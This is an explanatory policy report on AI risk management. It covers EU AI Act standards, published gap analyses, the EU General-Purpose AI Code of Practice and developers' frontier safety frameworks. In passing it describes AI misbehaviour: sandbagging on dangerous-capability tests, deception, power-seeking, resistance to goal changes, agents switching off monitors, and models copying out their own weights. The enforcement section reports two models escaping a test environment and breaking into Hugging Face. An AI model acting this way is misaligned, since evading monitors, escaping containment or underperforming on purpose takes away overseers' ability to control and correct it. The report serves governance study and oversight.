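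With this shortcut, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, so a flaw that a national body noticed could remain in the first edition. CEN and CENELEC argue that an open enquiry preserves transparency and inclusiveness. Before that stage, outsiders have little information because the drafts are confidential. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

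Legislators meanwhile postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay in standards as one reason for amending the Act. It moved the rules for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that JTC 21 finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and then sent it to the Commission. The draft's enquiry began in May 2026, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany took comments on a German-language version until 11 November, which left seven weeks to meet the end-of-year target. Enquiries for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) also opened in May, according to their catalogue records.

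| Standard | Subject | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry from May 2026; German comments closed in November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy, robustness | In development in October 2026 |
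| prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Datasets, bias | In development in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment framework | Conformity assessment | In development in October 2026 |

The hiring firm can therefore follow a cited standard for its quality management system but not yet for its risk analysis. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it if the remaining texts are late again.

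The postponement did not apply to the developer of the underlying model. The developer's duties under the Act have applied since August 2025, but there is no harmonised standard to follow and the Commission has not requested one.

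## What published gap analyses found

A gap analysis compares documents with a list of things they should cover. Several researchers have compared AI risk management standards with what frontier developers do or should do. They broadly agree that the standards offer a sound general process but very little on dangerous models. The size of the gap is harder to establish because it depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the comparison.

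### How the setup affects the result

In a gap analysis, an analyst chooses a list of risks or practices and a set of documents, records how well each document covers each item, and then judges which gaps matter. The wording of the list alone can decide the result, as in the case of ISO/IEC 42001.

| Item on the list | Does ISO/IEC 42001 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | Yes, through its impact assessment |
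| Biological weapons | No |
| A process for assessing misuse | Yes |
| A limit on how much a model may help novices | No |

Checking standards against a broad list of risks hides the gap, but a narrow list can exaggerate it, because a competent developer would consider biological weapons when assessing foreseeable misuse, even if a standard doesn't name them. Matching single words can also mislead. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary of the risk management guidance, lists 11 objectives for organisations to consider, including safety and security. An analyst could tick "security", although the word gives a developer no reason to test whether its model can attack other people's computers.

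*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, also does not map directly to the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires an impact assessment but does not list categories of risk, so auditors have to supply their own list. Four IEEE standards do fit into the taxonomy, but they cover transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias and explainability, not catastrophic risk.

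*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates 21 documents, including laws, company policies and declarations, on 29 risks. A document scores 1 if it mentions a risk, 2 if it has provisions to reduce it, and 3 if it also has an enforcement mechanism. The 609 scores average 0.64.

That average is informative about AI governance as a whole, but it would be a poor measure of a technical standard. A standard with a precise test for biological uplift would score only 2 out of 3 for that risk unless somebody enforced it. The average also favours documents that mention every risk. A text that earned full marks on three catastrophic risks and ignored the other 26 would average 9/29, or 0.31, while a declaration that only mentioned all 29 would average 1. The analyst published the excerpts and reasoning behind each score, so readers can recalculate the average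 for the risks they care about.

Other researchers have automated the coding. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a pilot it ran with the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains a widely used taxonomy of AI risks. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then mapped more than 950. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure and lack of robustness are among the most frequently covered subjects in the current collection of about 1,000 documents. Risks from interactions between AI agents are among the least covered.

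The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model used for its *AI Governance Map* tends to overstate coverage when a document contains governance-related language. An earlier version of the map rejected its own result for "governance failure" because the model had misapplied the category. Most of the collection consists of US government documents, many of them only proposals, so it reveals little about formal standards.

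No comparable mapping of the ISO/IEC texts to MIT's taxonomy appears to exist. Cost may be one obstacle, since ISO/IEC charge 159 Swiss francs for the 34-page TS 8200. Confidentiality is another. When Nannini and colleagues studied the European drafts in early 2026, only the quality management standard had been through public enquiry. For the rest, they worked out from the AI Act what each standard would need to contain. This method is sensible for advising companies, but it cannot reveal omissions in the drafts because it rests on the assumption that the drafters will cover everything the law requires.

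### Developer frameworks compared with four standards

The most detailed comparison is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025). It compares the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the medical device standard ISO 14971. It lists risk management practices and discusses each one in prose, without scores.

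| Component | Stronger in the standards | Stronger in the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Accountable top management, separate oversight, adequate resources, continual improvement | Incident reporting, outside testing |
| Risk criteria | Criteria linked to likelihood and severity, with reasons | Specific capability thresholds |
| Risk identification | A definition of risk, a systematic search, attention to the limits of knowledge | A list of catastrophic risks to assess |
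| Risk analysis | Several methods, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Model evaluations, with early signs that trigger deeper tests |
| Risk evaluation | Evaluation before and after safeguards, with a record of the decision | Set consequences, such as stopping development |
| Risk treatment | A justified plan and a check of the remaining risk | Safeguards for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release |

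Most of the frameworks leave the definition of risk implicit, although OpenAI refers to "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline. The omission matters because marginal risk depends on the baseline. If novices complete 60% of a laboratory protocol with the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, 25% with only the internet, and 55% with a rival's model, the marginal effect is 35 percentage points against the internet but only 5 against the rival. A developer that has not committed to a baseline can wait for the results and then choose the one that makes its model look safer.

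Developers also give few reasons for the thresholds in their frameworks. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, while developers' thresholds mostly describe a dangerous scenario in words. For example, "the model can help a novice make a biological weapon" specifies an ability, but not how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill. It is also unclear whether thresholds at the same tier for weapons and for automated AI research represent similar risks.

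This criticism is fair, but following ISO 31000 would not by itself produce a better number, because the standard leaves the criteria to each organisation. The aviation limit comes from a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

The gap on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is smaller than it appears in the table. Meta's framework includes an assessment of residual risk before deployment decisions, and Microsoft's includes weighing it against the model's benefits. The other frameworks cover which safeguards a developer may use in more detail than how much risk remains after them.

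Ziosi and colleagues find that Microsoft's and Anthropic's frameworks explicitly address serious incident reporting, while ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not. Part of this gap exists because the comparison excludes management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Annex A of that standard includes controls for letting people report adverse impacts and for telling users about incidents, though neither control requires a company to inform a public authority.

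OpenAI's framework refers to third-party evaluations and stress tests of its safeguards, whereas risk management standards rarely go beyond consulting outside experts. This finding is more robust, because audits against ISO/IEC 42001 do not test models either.

All these findings concern documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that developers may consider uncertainties, record their risk evaluations and plan their safeguards internally without publishing the details. The paper's 23 authors include people from SaferAI, the AI Standards Hub and the Standards Council of Canada but nobody from the five developers, so they had no inside account to compare with the published texts.

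### Open problems

A larger group, again led by Marta Ziosi, looked at what a good standard would need to say and whether anyone knows how to say it. For *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of the ISO 31000 process. They set out 39 unsolved problems, and for each one they named the people who should work on it and, with one exception, a type:

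- Experts lack scientific or technical consensus.
- Frontier AI practice is misaligned with established risk management, or challenges it.
- Experts know roughly what to do, but organisations implement it poorly.

Existing standards offer useful methods at every stage, but most of these methods depend on knowledge that is scarce for frontier AI.

IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques, includes the planning principle that organisations should reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British nuclear regulation, which applies this principle, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and operators must reduce risks between these limits where practicable. Frontier developers instead use capability thresholds, and often judge a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists.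 The study warns that this could hide a gradual rise in danger. If every new model adds 10% to the risk and each developer compares its model only with the previous one, every increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high.

Engineers can identify risks with a hazard and operability study, in which they go through a design and consider what would happen if there were no flow, more pressure or less heat. This works well for a chemical plant with a known set of pipes. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of parameters, and its behaviour may depend on the tools that other companies connect to it. Databases of past AI incidents are of limited help because they over-represent publicized cases and cannot include events that have never happened.

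The analysis stage raises the most problems. Nuclear engineers build tree diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes and forward to its consequences, and estimate a probability for each branch. Frontier developers rely mainly on model evaluations, which measure what a model can do but not how often someone would use that ability to cause harm. IEC 31010 also calls for independent review, but Ziosi and colleagues find that standards offer little guidance on securing independence. In many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor and could block publication of bad results.

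At the evaluation stage, standards describe ways to combine several risks into an overall judgement. It is unclear how these methods would apply to a model that poses risks as different as discrimination and biological weapons, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

Guide 51 puts safer design first among mitigations, and the closest equivalent for a model is filtering its training data. Evidence suggests that filtering can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but works less well on simpler tendencies such as abusive language. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training, usually only suppresses it, and determined users can often bring it back.

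Counting the problems by type shows where each kind of difficulty lies.

| Stage | No consensus | Misaligned with risk management | Poor implementation | No type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Identification | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 12 | 1 |

"No consensus" could mean that the evidence is missing or that people with different interests disagree. For standards bodies the difference is important, since a committee can negotiate a compromise between interests but cannot vote an experimental result into existence. Six of the eight problems are mainly about missing evidence:

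- how well new safeguards work in practice
- how to keep capability tests valid as models improve
- what test results imply about harm in the real world
- how to build risk models that leave out nothing important
- whether unlearning lasts
- how to steer a model's behaviour reliably

The other two problems also involve competing interests. Outside assessors want deep access to models, while developers want to protect their secrets. Investigators want to trace harmful output back to a model, which may conflict with users' privacy. Ziosi and colleagues list standards bodies among those who should work on both, but not on any of the six problems that mainly need evidence. Overall, they assign standards bodies a role in 12 of the 39 problems.

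On these figures, missing scientific consensus accounts for only about a fifth of the problems, but it probably matters more than that. Many of the 18 misalignment problems arise because developers depart from the standards' usual practice of combining likelihood and severity. They may have good reason to. Nobody has historical data on loss of control, for example, so any estimate of its likelihood would be largely guesswork. These problems are classed as misalignment because developers' practice differs from established risk management, but the underlying cause may be the same lack of scientific consensus.

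The counts also depend on how finely the researchers divided each subject. They caution that an area may show few problems because people do not yet understand it well enough to describe them. Their review of mitigations excluded security, so the counts for that stage omit problems such as preventing the theft of a model. Ziosi, James Gealy and several others worked on both this study and the 2025 comparison, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

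### The Berkeley profile

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to fill the gap by adding frontier content to an existing process. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* gives guidance to developers of the largest models. A profile applies a general framework to a particular setting. This one takes its structure from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It is also designed for use with ISO/IEC 23894.

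The profile picks out a set of high-priority steps as minimum expectations. They fit fairly easily into the ISO/IEC 23894 cycle.

| ISO/IEC 23894 step | Minimum expectation in the profile |
|---|---|
| Risk criteria | Set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks |
| Identification | Look for foreseeable misuse, including help with weapons, and for possible catastrophic impacts |
| Analysis | Use red teams to find dangerous capabilities, and track important risks that nobody can measure yet |
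| Evaluation | Check all these steps before major decisions to develop or deploy a model |
| Treatment | Use measures such as gradual scaling, staged release and independent audits |
| Reporting | Inform downstream developers, regulators and affected communities |

The profile lists biological weapons among its examples of misuse, so the hypothetical model's developer would find them harder to overlook than with ISO/IEC 23894 alone. It also covers decisions about major investments in development, so the developer should consider the risk before paying to train the model, when cancelling is cheaper.

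The profile also names loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its dangerous abilities. For unacceptable risks, it quotes NIST's advice that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. But its minimum expectations contain no numerical limit, so the developer still decides what counts as unacceptable. Version 1.1, from January 2025, leaves AI agents for future versions.

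The profile is voluntary and is not a formal standard. But it is good evidence that the structure of ISO/IEC 23894 does not prevent coverage of catastrophic risk, since a group of eight people added the relevant risks and practices. They could not supply the kind of answer that *Open Problems* finds missing, such as how well a red team's results predict real attacks.

### Coverage of five frontier risks

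The next table grades the main formal texts on the five groups of risk, using the levels of coverage from 1 (names the risk) to 5 (lets an outsider check). An asterisk marks a general requirement that applies to a risk without naming it. "Preview" includes extracts, contents lists and catalogue entries.

| Text | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Evidence |
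|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | None | None | None | None | None | Secondary |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | None | None | 1 | None | None | Preview |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | None | None | None | None | None | Preview, secondary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 3* | 3* | 1 | None | 3* | Full text |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | None | None | None | None | None | Preview |
| TS 8200 | None | None | 3 for failures, at most 1 for resistance | None | None | Preview |
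| TR 5469 | None | None | 1 | None | None | Preview |
| IEEE 7009 | None | None | 3 for failures | None | None | Preview |
| TS 42119-2 | None | None | None | None | None | Preview |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft) | None | None | None | None | None | Preview |
| EN 18286 | None | None | None | None | None | Secondary |
| prEN 18228, high-risk systems only | 3* | 3* | 3* | None | 3* | Preview, secondary |
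| prEN 18229-1, high-risk systems only | None | None | Probably 3 for failures | None | None | Secondary |
| TS 25568 (2024 outline) | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | Unclear | Early outline |

A grade of "none" is less certain when it is based on a preview rather than the full text. For instance, the contents list that DIN publishes for ISO/IEC 23894 shows annexes on objectives, risk sources and the AI life cycle. The standard has no annex on weapons, but its main clauses could still contain a sentence about them. Such a sentence would raise the grade to 1 at most, since the document is guidance. Secondary accounts are also less reliable because their writers may have left out material that did not interest them.

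A stricter analyst could reject the asterisked grades, because a company can satisfy a general requirement without considering the specific risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would then keep a 1 for manipulation, because its guidance mentions election deepfakes, but would have no grade for weapons or cyber offence. Only the TS 25568 outline would still have grades for those two risks. With or without the asterisked grades, no text reaches level four on any of the five risks, and none addresses automated AI research.

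## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The most detailed official text on frontier risk is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which did not come from a standards body. The chapter describes how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for developers of general-purpose models generally.

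### Drafting and legal standing

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the four working groups that drafted the Code. The three groups on safety and security were led by Matthias Samwald, a researcher in medical AI; Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Marta Ziosi, who led two of the gap analyses in the previous section, was a vice-chair, so the Code and those studies are not independent of each other.

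The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November 2024 and drew on nearly 430 submissions from industry, academia and civil society. The chairs took comments on the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 15 January. After the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March, they gathered views through a survey and workshops for model developers. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

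The chairs say the whole process took nine months, in a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. An International Standard takes about that long excluding drafting.

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Developers who do not sign must show compliance by other means. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives developers who follow it no presumption of conformity, and according to its text, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

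### Frameworks, named risks and analysis

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A developer begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk. The framework describes when the developer will run quick tests during a model's life, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as models become more capable. It also states when the developer expects a model to pass the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. Developers may base these forecasts on aggregate estimates they produce together. The developer gives an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and reassesses the framework at least once a year.

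The developer then identifies the systemic risks of a particular model. It must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code defines all four. Its definition of CBRN risks covers accidents as well as attacks, and its definition of harmful manipulation covers targeting a few people who make high-stakes decisions as well as large populations.

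The hypothetical model's developer could overlook biological risks under ISO/IEC 23894 but not under the Code. The Code's entry on loss of control is also broader than TS 8200. It mentions deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, so it covers a model that could obey an instruction but doesn't. The Code lists automated AI research among the capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk, rather than as a named risk. The entry on loss of control also refers to models that autonomously create or improve other AI.

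For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, collects outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The tests must be at least "state of the art". Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and use techniques that reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so the developer does not have to give a numerical probability for a biological attack.

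Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, which can include a version with few or no safeguards. The developer chooses the evaluators, but they cannot depend on it financially. The developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also go without them if the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Any model already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if it never went through this assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

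### Tiers and the decision to release

The developer next decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It may proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable.

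Suppose the hypothetical model's developer sets a biological tier at the point where novices complete 80% of a laboratory protocol, and a higher tier at 100%. In its own trial, novices complete 60%. An outside evaluator with better tools gets them to 72%. The developer adds a margin of 10 percentage points, which brings the figure to 82%, so it treats the model as having reached the lower tier. At that tier, its framework requires filters on biological questions. With the filters, novices complete 30% of the protocol, or 45% if they use known jailbreaks. The developer concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model.

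If the developer had set the lower tier at 95%, it could have released the same model without the filters. It would have had to justify that choice to the AI Office, but no figure in the Code would show the choice to be wrong.

This is still a considerable improvement on ISO/IEC 42001, under which an auditor had no grounds to object to a lenient criterion. Under the Code, the same developer would need a safety margin, an outside evaluator's results and an argument that its criterion keeps the risk acceptable. It would have to present all three to a regulator that can demand changes.

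The requirement for tiers is harder to apply to loss of control. The Code lets a developer use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four named risks, which include loss of control. A developer could count how often its agent switches off a monitor in a test, but scientists do not agree on whether that count predicts what the agent would do when it believes nobody is testing it. The Code requires a measurable answer anyway, which may push developers to build better tests or may give them a precise number that means little.

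### Safeguards, reports and incidents

Safety measures must withstand attempts to get around them. The chapter gives examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and expanding access in stages, but leaves the choice to the developer.

The Code is more specific about model theft. Developers must protect their models against outside groups and insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. The glossary describes an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. State hackers would have more resources, but developers need to plan for them only as "other expected threat actors". A model is exempt from these requirements if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download.

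In a Model Report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes how the developer uses the model to build or oversee other models, which gives the AI Office some information about automated AI research. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if it receives an interim version. The Office does not have to approve the model before its release.

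The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Each deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
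| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The remaining commitments cover record-keeping and responsibilities within the company. For example, the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

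| Step | Fixed in the chapter | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Four named risks | Other systemic risks, number of scenarios |
| Analysis | State-of-the-art tests, outside evaluators | Choice of tests and evaluators, form of the estimate |
| Acceptance | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Position of the tiers, size of the margin, limit of acceptable risk |
| Safeguards | Robustness against attack | Choice of safeguards |
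| Reporting | Contents and deadlines | How much the public sees |

The chapter names and defines all four risks and requires a process for each, so it reaches level three of the five levels of coverage without the qualifications that ISO/IEC 42001 needed. It only partly reaches level four, because it requires every developer to have a threshold but does not set one. It reaches level five in a stronger form than a management certificate, since outsiders test the model itself and a regulator sees the results. For automated AI research, it reaches level one, with some reporting.

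### Sources of the content

The steps follow the order in ISO 31000, and the estimate of probability and severity follows the AI Act's definition of risk. The allocation of responsibilities also has precedents outside AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report with a checklist for companies, relates these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

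The content specific to frontier AI, such as the capability tiers, is closer to the developers' own frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft with documents from several companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most of the safety measures. These passages do not prove that the companies follow their own policies. The drafters largely collected existing ideas and added an obligation to justify the result to a regulator.

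### The state of the art

The phrase "state of the art" sets the required quality of tests and risk models. The glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves. This definition is more demanding than the one in the draft European standard on risk management, so a new method for detecting deception could be mandatory for a frontier model's developer but optional for the maker of a hiring tool.

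Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify, or who settles a dispute. They argue that developers' practice cannot be the test by itself, and that the wider community of experts should establish the state of the art through scientific debate. They propose three criteria based on EU legal precedent:

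- Availability: developers can actually use the measure.
- Proportionality: its effectiveness justifies the burden.
- Verifiability: outsiders can check the claims made for it.

Suppose a university publishes a method for detecting models that underperform on purpose, two other laboratories reproduce the result, and the method adds 2% to the cost of testing. The method would probably meet all three criteria, and a developer that ignored it would no longer be using state-of-the-art tests. If the method instead required a year of work for each model, a developer could argue that it was disproportionate, though the study allows greater costs where risks are high or uncertain.

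The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by some of the co-authors, recommends that the AI Office keep a register of measures that currently qualify as state of the art. Anyone could submit evidence, and the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, would give opinions on contested cases. The register would make the Code much easier to apply, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable, because a developer can measure a risk with the best available method and still set its limit too high.

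### Signatories and the Taskforce

The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 are smaller companies that have no model with systemic risk, so that chapter does not currently apply to them. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that, in its view, go beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer is on the list. Meta and the Chinese companies must still comply with the Act for any model they place on the EU market.

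The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it meets with signatories to agree on how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports on the session of 17 July 2026, where the AI Office explained how developers can improve their risk assessments by studying how a released model is used. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some frameworks include in case a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system.

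These clauses could make the tiers ineffective, because a developer whose model has exceeded one could argue that releasing it makes little difference when a rival has already released a similar model. The clauses remain available, but the AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

### Enforcement

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

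The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). By late November the Commission had not announced any fine or ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

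The best known of these incidents shows a weakness in the rules. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that it was unclear how the Act applied to the case, because it generally exempts testing before release.

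The Code commits signatories to report incidents throughout a model's life, including development, and gives them five days to report serious cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the AI Act, not the Code, so commitments that go further than the Act may be hard to enforce.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups say that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. Outside evaluators help with this, but the AI Office still depends on developers to disclose which models they have and what happened during internal tests.

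### Openness and speed

The Code lacked the safeguards of formal standard-setting. No national body voted on it, and nobody had to show that they had addressed sustained opposition. The Commission appointed the people who wrote it and then, with the AI Board, judged their work adequate. Participants could comment, but the second draft warned that even feedback the chairs had incorporated might not remain in the final text. Developers also had their own workshops.

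Defenders can reply that the drafting was in some ways more open than European standardisation often is. Anyone could read three successive drafts, whereas JTC 21's texts are confidential until the enquiry. The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, so weaker procedural safeguards are easier to accept, and companies can comply with the AI Act in another way.

Mätzler, who represents model developers in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the AI Office in practice uses the Code to judge even the companies that rejected it.

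Speed is the stronger argument for the Code. A formal standard begun at the same time would probably still be in draft. It is less certain that the Code can also be changed quickly. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. So far the AI Office has adjusted the Code mainly by interpreting it, through published reports and the Taskforce. This is faster than redrafting, but the Taskforce consists of signatories and the AI Office, so the academics and civil society groups who commented on the drafts have less say in how the Code is interpreted. The register that Eder and colleagues propose would restore some of their influence, because anyone could submit evidence to it.

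## Developers' own safety frameworks

The capability tiers in the Code of Practice come largely from safety frameworks that AI companies had already written for themselves. These frameworks cover only a few catastrophic risks, but they describe those risks far more specifically than any formal standard does. Each company decides what its framework contains and when to change it.

### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

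Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR published a primer on such frameworks the same month, and OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

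### How a framework works

The frameworks have several elements in common, according to METR (2025), including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting a release. For the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, a framework might deal with biological risk like this:

1. Risk: the developer names biological weapons as a danger.
2. Capability threshold: it decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can help a novice make a known pathogen.
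3. Evaluation: it runs a trial in which novices complete 60% of a laboratory protocol with the model and 25% with only the internet.
4. Safeguard: it concludes that the model has reached the threshold, so it has to filter biological questions and protect the weights from thieves.
5. Decision: it tests the filters and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes this as an "if-then" structure with two thresholds. The first is the ability that triggers safeguards (step 2), and the second is the level of risk at which the developer may still release the model (step 5). METR noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is "acceptable".

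According to the Forum, frameworks are most useful for risks where the model adds something new and there is a credible route to sudden or irreversible harm on a large scale. Each of its members' frameworks covered at least two of three areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. Harmful manipulation was not on the Forum's list, but OpenAI now covers it in the document it wrote to meet the EU Code. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has not defined tiers for it.

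### The current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions, and in May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and EU rules. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, reports that Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, adding "Tracked Capability Levels" that give earlier warning. The table uses the framework's September 2025 wording.

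| Developer | Biological threshold | Threshold for automated research or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles because of automated research |
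| OpenAI | Tier 2: the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tier 2: the model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and reliably evades detection |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

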